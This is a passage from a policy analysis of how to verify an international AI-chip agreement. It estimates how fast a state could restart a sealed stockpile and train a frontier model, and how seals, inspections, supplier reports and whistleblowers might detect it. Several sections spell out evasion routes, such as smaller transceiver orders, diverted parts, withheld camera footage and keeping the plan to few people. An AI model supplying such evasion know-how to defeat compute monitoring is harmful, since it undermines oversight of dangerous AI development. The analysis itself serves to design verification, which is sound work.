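Commercial experience suggests that powered buildings are harder to get than chips. In March 2024, analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote that a shortage of data-centre capacity was heavily limiting the AI build-out (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked ready buildings. His remark does not show how many chips were idle or for how long. According to the IEA, the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips was also in short supply by 2026, but that shortage would not affect chips already in storage.

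These delays apply to an ordinary customer at the back of a queue. A government could take transformers meant for other projects, or requisition a steelworks or aluminium smelter that already has a power connection of several hundred megawatts. It could also overrule local objections like those xAI faced when environmental and civil-rights groups challenged its generators under the Clean Air Act. American waiting times may be a poor guide to China, which has a large transformer industry. A state that planned far enough ahead could also order equipment years early under cover of a normal project. McKinsey reports that the big cloud companies already reserve factory slots early and pay extra for certainty. The waiting lists are therefore better evidence of how long an improvised breakout would take than a planned one.

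### Three starting points

A sealed stockpile could be in one of three conditions. The chips might still be in a working hall with the power off, in a warehouse with a ready hall (a building with power and cooling already in place) somewhere else, or in a warehouse with no ready hall to move to. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume that the state does nothing until it breaks the seals.

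| Starting point | Slowest remaining step | First few thousand chips computing | All 100,000 chips computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in a working hall | Testing | 1 day to 1 week | Under 3 weeks |
| Warehouse, ready hall elsewhere | Installation | About 3 weeks | 3 to 11 weeks |
| Warehouse, no ready hall | Power | 2 to 3 months at Colossus's pace, over a year normally | 4 months at Colossus's pace, 1 to 3.6 years normally |

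Chips stored in a working hall already have their racks, pipes and cables in place. Engineers would have to restore the power, refill and restart the cooling loops, and replace whatever had failed. Nobody has published a record of restarting a large sealed cluster, so these numbers are guesses, with an upper limit taken from xAI's Colossus cluster. If xAI could go from an empty floor to training in 19 days, a state that skipped the physical installation should be faster.

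This is also the arrangement owners would probably like best, and the MIRI draft allows it. Drafters could make it safer by having inspectors remove the optical transceivers and store them elsewhere. The state would then have to refit or replace hundreds of thousands of them before it could train a large model, though it might still get a few thousand chips running over the short copper cables inside and between neighbouring racks.

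The estimates for a ready hall come from the Colossus dates. The short end is 19 days, the time xAI took to begin training, and assumes that a state could install all 100,000 chips in that time. The long end is 80 days, which xAI may have needed for the full cluster. xAI probably spent part of that time waiting for deliveries and power. A state that already had all the chips in storage and enough power connected would not have to wait, so the short end may be more realistic than it looks.

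Without a ready hall, the restart time depends mostly on construction and power. It could be four months for a state that found a suitable factory and enough generators, or several years for one that had to wait for a large transformer. This is the one case in which physical constraints seem to give a lot of warning, but it is also the one a state could most easily change in advance. If it built the hall beforehand, the restart itself would take only weeks.

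A training run on the scale of Grok 4's needs 58 days of computation, so breakout times from the first two starting points are not very different. Breakout would take under 80 days from a working hall and 11 to 19 weeks if the chips had to be moved to a ready hall elsewhere. The difference matters much more for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a state could pass within days from a working hall but would need about three weeks to pass if it had to move the chips first. Separating the chips from their halls therefore adds two or three weeks, a large increase over a few days but little help if the other side needs a month to respond.

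None of this does much to slow a small breakout. A thousand H100s need about 2 MW for the whole site, and many ordinary factories already have a connection that size. Two of the container-sized modules could hold all the equipment for them. Power Magazine reported that distribution transformers, the smaller kind that serve local sites, had become easier to buy even while large units still took more than two years to get. A state that got a thousand chips out of the store unnoticed could install them in a modest building and pass the draft's limit 12 days after switching them on.

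## Seals, inspections and notice of removal at the store

A state with a data hall ready could get stored chips running about three weeks after breaking the seals, and chips sealed in a working hall could restart within days. The other side's warning time depends on how quickly it learns that a seal has been broken, which could take minutes or months depending on how inspectors monitor the seals.

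### What a seal does

A seal is a tag that inspectors fasten through a hatch, a door or the lid of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. Anyone with a pair of cutters can get through the wire, so a seal lets inspectors detect tampering but does not prevent it. The IAEA puts seals on containers of nuclear material, important plant equipment and its own cameras, and its inspectors may come back years later to check them.

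At a chip store, inspectors could seal the warehouse doors or the individual crates. In a working hall, they could seal the switchgear that feeds the racks. These seals would show whether someone had restored the power but not whether anyone had removed chips, so the racks or doors would need seals too.

The table describes the main kinds of seal, drawing on the IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology* and another IAEA account of its equipment.

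| Seal | How it works | How inspectors read it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | A wire loop closes inside a copper and brass cap with unique marks on its inner surfaces | They cut the wire and take the seal to Vienna |
| Field-verifiable | The same idea in aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into the parts | With a handheld reader, on the spot |
| COBRA | Closing the seal cuts some strands of a fibre-optic cable at random, which leaves a unique pattern of light | With a camera, by comparing the pattern with a picture from the day of installation |
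| Electronic | A unit sends pulses of light round a fibre loop at short intervals and logs any opening | On site or remotely |

All but the electronic seal are passive, so inspectors learn of a breach only when they visit. The metal cap seal, in use since the 1960s, can add a further delay because inspectors can see a cut wire on the spot but can confirm that the seal itself is genuine only at headquarters. The field-verifiable seal removes that step, and the IAEA planned to expand its use from 2023 until it had replaced all the metal seals.

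The log in an electronic seal is nearly as useful as its speed. If inspectors return after 90 days and find a passive seal broken, the breakout could be anywhere from one to 89 days old, and a cautious government would have to assume 89. An electronic seal records the date, time and duration of each opening, so the government would know roughly how much of the 77 days in the worked example remained.

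A camera has the same delay as a passive seal if inspectors collect its recordings at their next visit, and hardly any if it transmits them. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 installed seals. Its newest cameras have tamper-indicating housings and can run on batteries for long periods, so an owner can't stop one by cutting the power.

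Sealing every rack would be a lot of work. A stockpile of 100,000 chips would fill about 1,560 racks. Checking one seal per rack every month would take nearly 19,000 checks a year, compared with the 27,900 seals the IAEA checked in all of 2021. Sealing the doors instead would cut the number to a few dozen, but inspectors would have to attend whenever someone went in, even to fix a leaking roof.

Seals can fail, and inspectors therefore often combine them with other seals or with cameras.

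### How long a breach can go unseen

If a state breaks passive seals just after a scheduled visit, no one finds out until the next visit. In the worked example, the restart takes 19 days and the run takes 58, for a total of 77 days. With visits every 90 days, the state finishes 13 days before the inspectors return, so the warning time is −13 days.

Unpredictable visits remove the safe moment. If inspectors are equally likely to come on any day and average one visit every T days, the chance that they come on a given day is 1/T. The chance that nobody comes for t days is (1 − 1/T)^t, which is close to e^(−t/T). The chance that they have discovered the breach by day t is therefore:

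1 − e^(−t/T)

This assumes that any visit would reveal the breach. The table gives the result for three dates in the example, counted from when the seals are broken. The chips are ready on day 19, and the run is complete on day 77. A government that needs 30 days to respond, the placeholder response time used earlier, would need an alarm by day 47.

| Average time between visits | Discovered by day 19 | Discovered by day 47 | Discovered by day 77 |
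|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 19% | 41% | 57% |
| 30 days | 47% | 79% | 92% |
| 7 days | 93% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If visits average 90 days apart, the state is no longer certain to succeed and faces a 57% chance that inspectors find the broken seals before it finishes the run. That might be enough to deter the state. But it is much less reassuring to a government that wants to stop the run, because more than half the time the visit comes too late to help.

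Random visits also have a drawback when inspections are frequent. Fixed monthly visits would certainly expose the breach by day 30, leaving at least 47 days of warning, but random visits averaging one a month would leave a 21% chance that nobody had come by day 47. For a 90% chance of discovery by day 47, random visits alone would have to average one every 20 days, or about 18 a year. The sensible arrangement is probably to visit at fixed intervals shorter than the breakout time and add a few surprise visits.

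Seals and cameras that report remotely cut the delay to about a day. The signal arrives within seconds or minutes, but someone has to notice it, rule out a fault and tell a government. In the example, a one-day delay leaves 76 days of warning for the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 18 days for 10²⁴. The owner could still cut the connection and blame a storm, so an agreement would have to treat a lost signal as a reason to send someone the same day. Deciding how seriously to take the lost signal is a separate and difficult judgement.

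Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that using breakout time to schedule inspections is much harder for AI than for uranium, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and nobody understands well how computation translates into performance. They would rather build checks into the chips, which could then block prohibited work.

For a sealed store, their objection applies to the length of the training run but not to the installation. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the breakout time would fall from 77 days to about 38 after one year in storage and 25 after two. With a 30-day response time, the longest safe interval between visits would drop from 47 days to 8 in the first year, and after two years no interval would be short enough. This is a strong argument for watching the store continuously, since a visiting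 schedule written into a treaty could be out of date before the first annual review.

### The MIRI draft's rules

The MIRI draft provides for continuous monitoring. Separately, it requires each government to update its register of chips at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the 16-chip threshold, along with the equipment that connects them. The register gives no warning by itself because it is the owner's declaration, but inspectors can check their counts against it. If they counted only when a new register arrived, the 77-day breakout would fit between two counts.

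The draft closes this gap by requiring governments to accept continuous on-site verification at declared sites, including those where the chips are switched off. Scher and colleagues list resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic among the possible methods. In the arithmetic above, continuous verification reduces T from 90 days to a day or less and restores the 76 days of warning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two inspectors permanently at every commercial nuclear power plant in the country.

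The draft allows less physical access to sites that matter for national security and relies more on automated monitoring there. Military chips might therefore be the least well monitored, with a country depending on equipment inside its rival's base. However, Scher and colleagues suggest that every cluster should be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights, so inspectors could investigate within a day or two if a camera stopped transmitting.

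Who the inspectors work for also affects the delay. In the 2025 paper, the United States and China monitor each other, with the technical body coordinating, and their inspectors would presumably report straight home. In another version of the text, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency does the verification. That might look fairer to other countries, but a government would then learn of a broken seal only after the agency decided to tell it.

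Scher and colleagues also mention remote deactivation, which would go further than a seal by letting the Executive Council disable chips when it could not verify compliance. This would need hardware that today's chips lack. The Council also works by consensus, so the owner might be able to veto an order to disable its own chips.

Under a separate rule in the draft, a government must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, the technical body must approve it, and inspectors may watch. The rule makes any unannounced movement a violation, whatever explanation the owner offers, so it helps even though a state about to break out would not give notice.

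The notice requirement also applies to a state that tries to use a lawful transfer as cover, say by asking to move 100,000 chips to a powered hall for permitted inference. The state would have to wait 14 days from the notice and then spend 19 installing the chips, so it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP after about 33 days. A rival that became suspicious on the first day would have just enough time to respond, assuming the 30-day placeholder for response time. The need for approval protects the rival more than the notice does, because the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions and so could block the transfer outright.

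Emergency transfers are the weak point. An owner can move chips for safety or security reasons first and tell the other side afterwards, "as soon as practicable". The technical body then checks that the transfer happened as reported. Some exception is necessary because a warehouse could catch fire at any time, but the drafters could tighten it by setting a notification deadline in hours and requiring that the chips go only to another declared store.

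Inspectors could also watch the gates of fenced stores. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty allowed inspectors to weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving certain former missile plants if the vehicles were large enough to carry a relevant missile. Chips are harder to catch this way because a thousand would fit in one lorry and a few eight-chip servers would fit in a van, so inspectors would have to check nearly everything that left the store.

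### Stored tanks in Europe

The closest precedent for storing usable equipment under international rules is the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed mainly to make a surprise attack impossible. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals but no more than 16,500 in active units. An alliance with its full allowance therefore had to keep 3,500 working tanks, which it still owned, in "designated permanent storage sites".

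The storage rules rely on fences, declared numbers and notice rather than seals. The table lists the main rules, with an illustrative equivalent for chips.

| Rule for stored tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery | Possible rule for chips |
|---|---|
| Owners declare each site's coordinates and the numbers held there by type | A register for each store |
| A continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates for equipment | Few exits, each with a camera |
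| Storage and maintenance buildings only, with no firing ranges or training areas | No power or cooling that could run the chips |
| 42 days' notice before removal, stating the numbers, dates, destination and purpose | The same, with the destination open to inspection |
| Each alliance may have at most 550 tanks, 1,000 armoured vehicles and 300 artillery pieces out at once | A cap on chips outside the store |
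| Return within 42 days, except for industrial rebuilding | A much shorter limit |
| Each site may send out 10% of its holdings in each category for maintenance without notice, or 10 items if that is fewer | A repair allowance below 16 chips |
| Equipment stored anywhere else counts as active | Chips outside a declared store count as running |

The ban on firing ranges is the most useful idea for chips. The treaty's drafters did not want a store that could double as a base, and a chip store with its own power and cooling could similarly double as a data center. An agreement that copied the European rule would have to require moving the chips somewhere they could not run, whereas the MIRI draft lets them stay in a working data hall.

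A 42-day notice period would be three times as long as the one in the MIRI draft. In the example of a lawful transfer used as cover, it would lengthen the time from the notice to passing 10²⁴ FLOP from 33 days to 61. A government with a 30-day response time would then have a month to decide what to do. However, honest owners would have to wait six weeks to move chips between two stores.

Other parts of the treaty would work badly for chips. A tank can leave its store for 42 days and return unchanged, but a chip can do a great deal of computing in that time. If a state removed 100,000 chips and took 19 days to install them, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the remaining 23 days. Even a thousand chips running for all 42 days would perform more than three times the computation the MIRI draft allows. A cap on numbers is therefore not enough, and inspectors would have to accompany any chips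 that leave the store.

The treaty's final articles also required a state to give 150 days' notice before withdrawing, and the other members to hold a conference within 21 days of that notice. In July 2007 Russia said it would suspend its obligations after 150 days. The other members did not change its mind in that time, and the suspension took effect that December.

### North Korea, 2002

States have openly removed IAEA seals from nuclear sites more than once. Inspectors knew almost immediately when North Korea did so in 2002 and Iran in 2006.

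North Korea had stopped the reactor and related plants at its Nyongbyon site under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States, and the IAEA monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. On 12 December 2002 the government told the agency that it would restart the facilities (IAEA 2002). It asked the agency to remove seals and cameras from all of North Korea's nuclear facilities and, according to an IAEA report to its governing board, threatened to remove them itself if the agency did not act quickly. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, replied the same day, urging North Korea not to touch the equipment and proposing an urgent meeting of technical experts.

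According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, North Korea wrote again on 14 December, now saying that the status of its facilities was a matter between itself and the United States, outside any agreement with the IAEA. On 21 December, nine days after its first letter, it cut most of the seals at the reactor. It then removed the seals from a pond holding some 8,000 used fuel rods, which the IAEA noted contained a significant amount of plutonium. The IAEA reported that on 23 and 24 December North Korea did the same at the fuel fabrication plant and at the reprocessing plant, where it could extract that plutonium.

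When North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors, the detection delay was practically zero because, by the IAEA's account, the inspectors watched officials cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. The inspectors recovered the recordings from 15 cameras before they left.

Other governments had time to act but could not agree on what to do. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, and the IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council on 12 February. On 27 February American officials said that the reactor was running again, 68 days after the first seals were removed and 11 weeks after the first letter. The Security Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

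### Iran, from 2006

The seals in Iran covered equipment that the country had put aside during a voluntary suspension of uranium enrichment agreed with European governments. Iran announced in a note of 3 January 2006 that it would resume research from 9 January, according to the IAEA's *Statement by Iran on Resumption of Research Activities* (2006). The IAEA asked for clarification, and ElBaradei called on Iran to maintain the suspension.

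On 7 January Iran asked the agency to remove particular seals within two days, some at Natanz, its main enrichment site, and others at two related locations. The IAEA (2006) reported that the seals covered centrifuge components, special steel and aluminium, and manufacturing equipment. On 10 January the agency's inspectors confirmed that removal had started. Iran's deputy nuclear chief told reporters that work was resuming that day, and EU officials objected that this broke their agreement with Iran, according to the German broadcaster DW (2006).

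The Iranian case resembles the likely start of a chip breakout more closely than the North Korean case does. The sealed items were parts that Iran still had to assemble, much as crated chips still need a data hall and cabling. Iran also kept the inspectors involved, which made the step look less alarming. It removed the first seal a week after the announcement.

The IAEA's board asked Iran on 4 February to restore the suspension. Two days later Iran demanded in a letter that the agency remove the remaining seals and cameras by mid-month and said it would end its voluntary cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rejecting Cooperation, Iran Asks IAEA to Remove Seals, Cameras* (2006). On 11 April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to the low level that power reactors use. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on 23 December, 347 days after the seals came off.

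Against that record, the 30-day response time in the worked example looks optimistic for any action that needs a United Nations vote. A government acting alone could move much faster. But if the response to a chip breakout took as long as the one in 2006, a state would have time to complete four runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even if the seal sent an alert instantly.

Iran later limited monitoring without breaking any seals. In February 2021 it stopped applying the extra inspection measures in its 2015 nuclear deal. Cameras kept recording at some sites, but Iran withheld the footage, so inspectors learned nothing from equipment designed to shorten the detection delay. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras. After Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025, it suspended cooperation with the IAEA and the inspectors left the country. At the end of the year they had not returned to the bombed enrichment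 sites, and the agency could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium.

Withholding a chip store's camera footage would be a smaller and more deniable step than cutting a seal, and other governments tolerated it in Iran for more than a year. An agreement could let the other side treat the seals as broken if the footage stopped for more than, say, three days and inspectors could not get in to count the chips.

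## Orders for equipment and the hiring of workers

A state that has to prepare a hall will spend months buying equipment and finding people to install it before it breaks any seals, and many of these suppliers and workers will be outside the government. In the worked example, an alarm on the day of the first order would give 180 days of warning for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 76 days for an alarm on the day after the seals break.

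The equipment maker usually learns of an order first, because it needs a specification and a delivery address. Customs officers see whatever crosses a border, and lenders see the larger payments. In a tight market, competitors may notice that their own deliveries have slipped. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes customs data and financial intelligence among the methods a government could use without access to the other side's sites. Customs data would help it track critical hardware, and financial intelligence would help it identify large AI-related transactions.

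Few of these people have any duty to tell a foreign government, and most see only one item, so they would miss what might be the most suspicious thing about a breakout order, its lack of servers. An ordinary company building a hall for 100,000 chips has to buy the chips as well. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put the servers for a cluster of that size at more than $4 billion. A state with a sealed stockpile already has the chips, so it would need to order only the network, cooling and power equipment.

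### Optical transceivers

Optical transceivers are probably the most informative purchase, because they have little use outside data networks. A large order also suggests training more strongly than an order for transformers or chillers would, because inference can run on slower links.

The number of transceivers per chip depends on the network. With three layers of switches running at full speed, each chip's traffic crosses one link to a first switch, another to a second, and another to a third. At two transceivers per link, each chip needs six. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* describes an Nvidia scenario with the same ratio, 2.4 million transceivers for 400,000 chips.

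An H100 cluster can manage with fewer. Each chip has a link of 400 gigabits per second, and a switch can use 800-gigabit modules that each serve two chips. Only the chip's own end of the first link then needs a whole transceiver, and the other five ends need half of one each:

1 + (5 × ½) = 3.5 transceivers per chip

Other estimates of the number of optical transceivers needed vary widely. Marvell, an American chip company, estimated that a cluster of 32,000 chips needs about 70,000, according to Converge Digest's *Scaling Data Centers Optics to 800G, 1.6T, and Beyond* (2023). The research firm TrendForce expected the nearly 4 million AI chips that Google would ship in 2026 to need more than 6 million fast transceivers, as reported in I-Connect007's *Google's High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%*. Google's design uses copper for the short links.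 Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system uses no copper and needs 14 transceivers per chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *Hardware Architecture*.

How large such an order would look depends on the world's output. Makers shipped almost 20 million optical modules of 400 gigabits or more in the first three months of 2026, or about 6.6 million a month, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026).

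| Basis for the count | Transceivers per chip | For 100,000 chips | Share of one month's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chips, 2026 | 1.5 | 150,000 | 2% |
| Marvell's estimate, 2023 | 2.2 | 220,000 | 3% |
| H100s, calculation above | 3.5 | 350,000 | 5% |
| Nvidia's scenario | 6 | 600,000 | 9% |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 14 | 1.4 million | 21% |

An order for 350,000 would take about a twentieth of one month's world output. If the state spread its purchases over a year, it would need about 29,000 a month, or 0.4% of monthly output, too little to detect in market statistics.

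Such an order is also becoming harder to spot as the market grows. Makers shipped just over 42 million of these modules in 2025, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026), so the same order would have been about 10% of an average month's shipments that year. TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) projected more than 92 million transceivers for 2026, up from 26.5 million in 2023.

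A state trying to stay unnoticed could make the order smaller still. Patel and Nishball explain that putting the first switch in the middle of each rack lets copper cables, which reach less than three metres, replace the transceivers on the first link. In the calculation above, that would cut the number of transceivers to two per chip. Operators also commonly make the top layer of the network slower than the rest, by a factor of seven in one design Patel and Nishball describe. Doing both would leave about 1.14 transceivers per chip, or 114,000 in all. Training would run less efficiently, but a state hoping to gain a lead might accept that.

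For a single maker, however, the order would be very large. Applied Optoelectronics (2026), a Texas company, reported a capacity of nearly 200,000 units a month in August and expected to reach about 650,000 fast modules a month by the end of the year. An order for 350,000 would have filled its factories for almost two months in the summer, or just over two weeks at the higher rate, so its sales staff would almost certainly have noticed it.

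It is unclear how they interpreted it. The company expected demand to exceed its capacity until mid-2027, so it would have had plenty of other urgent customers. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* (2026) summarises a market report that found cloud companies were expanding from two or three suppliers to between five and seven, so it is currently normal for a large buyer to approach a maker for the first time.

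The shortage of optical transceiver modules makes a new buyer easier for monitors to notice, because the buyer has to displace another customer in the queue. According to TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026), the lasers inside the modules are scarce, and Nvidia and other large buyers are securing parts through long-term agreements. But a state whose own cloud companies held such agreements could divert modules from their regular deliveries without placing a new order.

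The location of the factories would give China an advantage. Innolight and Eoptolink, both Chinese, ranked first and second by revenue in 2025, ahead of the American company Coherent. Innolight alone earned more than $5 billion of the roughly $19 billion that Cignal AI counted. If the United States bought from either of them, Chinese officials could find out by asking. If China bought from them, the parts might never leave the country, and Americans would have no customs record to check. China's advantage may shrink, since TrendForce reports that American firms are moving production to contractors in Southeast Asia, but this would mostly help the United States hide its own orders from China.

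Plug-in transceivers may also stop being the part to monitor, because NVIDIA is selling switches with the optical parts built in. Cignal AI expects only modest shipments of these switches in 2026 but tens of millions of ports a year by 2030. An agreement that covers plug-in transceivers would need to cover these switches too. That could make monitoring easier, because far fewer companies make the switches than the transceivers.

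### Cooling and power equipment

Chillers cool the water that carries heat out of a hall, and coolant distribution units pump liquid through the servers. The table gives illustrative quantities for 100,000 H100s, assuming 2 MW chillers, 100 MW transformers and one coolant distribution unit per rack, as at Colossus.

| Equipment | Rough quantity | Could the buyer want it for a permitted data centre? | Other ordinary buyers |
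|---|---|---|---|
| Chillers | About 70, or far fewer in a cool climate | Yes | Hospitals, offices, factories |
| Coolant distribution units | About 1,560 | Yes, if it has dense, liquid-cooled racks | Few outside computing |
| Large transformers | 2 or 3 | Yes | Grid companies, heavy industry |
| Generators | 230 to 350 MW in total | Yes | Power companies, and any site that needs backup |

Each of these purchases has a lawful explanation. The pumping units are the most specific sign of an AI data centre, because hardly anyone needs 1,560 of them except to cool racks of AI servers or a supercomputer. But new halls for permitted inference use the same racks, so even correctly identifying an AI data centre under construction would not show what it was for.

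Orders for large transformers would give the earliest sign, because waiting lists are long, but also the least specific. Two or three units would not stand out among a national grid's purchases, and a grid company could order them years ahead for a substation near an empty warehouse.

### When orders show nothing, and what supplier reports would add

In some cases there would be no order to find. If the chips are sealed in a working hall, all the parts may already be there. A state could also have bought the parts before the agreement, and could easily have them left over without planning to. An owner who moved 100,000 chips from a training cluster into a warehouse would have about 350,000 spare transceivers, which a seal on the chips would not cover. A state might also strip parts from its permitted inference clusters, which can run with slower links.

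Monitoring equipment orders would also miss small breakouts. A cluster of 1,000 chips that used copper cables for the first links would need only about 1,000 transceivers, which a distributor might have in stock.

A treaty could close part of the gap by extending a register like the one in the MIRI draft to spare transceivers and having inspectors store the surplus under seal, away from the chips. A state that wanted to restart would then have to break a second set of seals or buy new parts, so orders would become a more useful sign of a planned restart.

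Supplier reporting would require equipment makers to tell the monitoring body about large sales and name the buyer. The time this could save depends on how often the reports come. In the table, the state places its order on day 0 or day 60 of the worked example, and the monitoring body learns of it from the next report, which in the worst case arrives a full interval later. The first figure in each pair is the warning before the end of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the second is the warning before 10²⁴ FLOP.

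| Reports arrive | Order on day 0 | Order on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Every 7 days | 173 and 115 days | 113 and 55 days |
| Every 30 days | 150 and 92 days | 90 and 32 days |
| Every 90 days | 90 and 32 days | 30 and −28 days |

Monthly reports would leave at least 30 days, the placeholder response time, in every case. Quarterly reports would leave too little time if the state ordered late. The warning times in the table are upper limits because they start when the report arrives, and a government that learned of a lawful sale would still have to find out what the parts were for.

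The greater benefit of reporting would be to give inspectors a claim they could check. If a buyer declares that 350,000 transceivers are going to a particular inference site, inspectors can go there and count them. Missing parts would be much stronger evidence than the purchase was. Drafters could go further, in the spirit of Wohlstetter's proposal, and make an undeclared purchase above some size a violation in itself.

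Inspectors would have to count transceivers fairly accurately. If a state runs a million permitted chips with 3.5 transceivers each, a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would need only a tenth as many transceivers as the state lawfully owns, and breakages would make the total uncertain. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each chip's link to its first switch fails once in five years on average, a new cluster of 100,000 chips will have its first failure in about 26 minutes. At that rate, the cluster would have 20,000 failures a year, and a million chips would have 200,000. Many failures need only a reset, so a state that claimed a new transceiver for each one could save up 350,000 in 21 months, enough for the secret cluster. To guard against this, inspectors could ask the state to hand over the broken transceivers.

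Reporting would be harder to organise for transceivers than for chips. MIRI counts on supplier audits to trace chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of those chips, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. By comparison, Cignal AI lists 40 companies in the wider optical market. A government could also order a domestic maker to leave a sale out of its report. Laser suppliers in another country would offer a partial check, because their sales could show that a factory bought lasers for a million modules but reported selling only 650,000.

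### Builders and technicians

Construction needs more people than any other stage. When Meta announced its data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024, it expected about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs. The site was to draw roughly ten times as much power as 100,000 H100s. Scaled by power, a hall for 100,000 H100s would need about 500 builders at the peak and 50 permanent staff, though a state trying to build one in four months, as xAI did, would presumably put far more builders on site at once.

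The workers who connect and test the equipment, such as high-voltage electricians and the engineers who test cooling systems under load, are harder to replace than general builders. McKinsey counts them among the possible roadblocks. A country short of them would have to take them off other projects, and the customers whose projects were delayed would find out. A government with large state construction companies could move its own crews without advertising jobs.

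Installing the network also takes a lot of labour. Assuming it takes two minutes to fit, clean and check a transceiver, 350,000 of them would take about 11,700 hours. Finishing in the 19 days of the worked example would require about 77 people on eight-hour shifts. If inspectors had removed the transceivers from a sealed working hall, refitting them in three days would require nearly 500 people. Patel and Nishball describe the cabling of one common network design as extremely time-consuming, because the two ends of a link can be 50 metres apart. They add that with the switch in the middle of the rack, a factory can test those links before delivery. A state that stored its chips in racks of this kind would need fewer technicians to restart them.

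Operating the finished cluster would require hardly any new hires. Servers break constantly, and according to Patel and Nishball a repair takes from several hours to days, so the cluster would need technicians on hand, but the state could borrow them from its permitted data centres. Foreign governments would be more likely to notice the workers who build the cluster.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

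People can also reveal what a purchase is for. Scher and colleagues note that setting up and running a data centre involves many kinds of people, including AI researchers, hardware vendors and air-conditioning installers. Few of them would need to know about a breakout, but electricians would know how much power the hall has, and pipefitters would know that it isn't a warehouse.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence as well-established ways of checking compliance. An employee might unintentionally reveal a violation in an interview. Because the interviewed side would worry about its secrets, the paper suggests limiting questions to a narrow scope agreed beforehand. It leaves spying to individual states, which have spent decades building the ability, because an international agency with that power would expose its members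 to new risks. Intelligence work has the advantage of not needing the other side's cooperation.

Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. The interviews would take place in neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety. Whistleblowers would get protection such as asylum, and a way to report despite intense state surveillance. The rating seems fair for setting up the programmes, but it is less certain that anyone would use them, since asylum does little for a technician whose parents are still in the home country.

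A rough calculation shows why secrecy depends on keeping the group small. If each person who understands the plan has a chance p of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person who knew of the plan had a one in a thousand chance of revealing it, an invented figure, the chance that at least one would do so is 5% for 50 people, 39% for 500 and over 99% for 5,000. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they don't, and a frightened workforce may all stay silent. Most builders would also not understand the plan, because a careful state would tell them that they were building an inference centre. It might tell only a few dozen officials the true purpose until the day it broke the seals.

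### Scientists who disappear from view

A state that wanted more than a copy of an existing model would also need researchers. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and notes a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. These figures suggest that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, few enough for an intelligence service to follow the most important ones. The MIRI post's author guesses that frontier algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate if the top 500 stopped, but calls this an uncertain gut estimate.

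The number of workers hired matters most for a long secret project that has to invent new methods. A state that broke its seals to repeat a known kind of training run could use engineers it already employed. AI systems are also doing a growing share of research, which would reduce how many people a state had to recruit. MIRI expects checks on research to become harder as that happens.

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant, noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission and concluded that the work had become secret. He had been looking through foreign physics journals in the university library at Voronezh for responses to his 1940 discovery, made with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and had found none. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a bomb project.

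Flyorov was right about the secrecy. American physicists had been holding back papers on fission since 1940, so the silence was well over a year old when he noticed it. He could not tell from it how far the Americans had got, and it also had an innocent explanation, since many physicists had left their usual subjects to work on radar. It is hard to say how much his letter achieved, because Soviet intelligence already had reports of the British work by then. Moscow approved a modest project that September.

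The same inference would be harder to make about AI. Companies already keep most details of their largest training runs secret, and under an agreement that banned much of the research, everyone would expect silence. A better sign might be a well-known researcher who left a job at a product company and turned up nowhere else. One such case would mean little, but thirty in a few months would be worth asking about.

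### How early and how ambiguous

The table lists the signs in the rough order they would appear. The timings are estimates for a state that has to prepare a hall. A state that already has a hall ready would show only the last few signs.

| Sign | When it could appear | How ambiguous it is |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for large transformers and generators | A year or more before the seals break | Very, since any large industry buys them |
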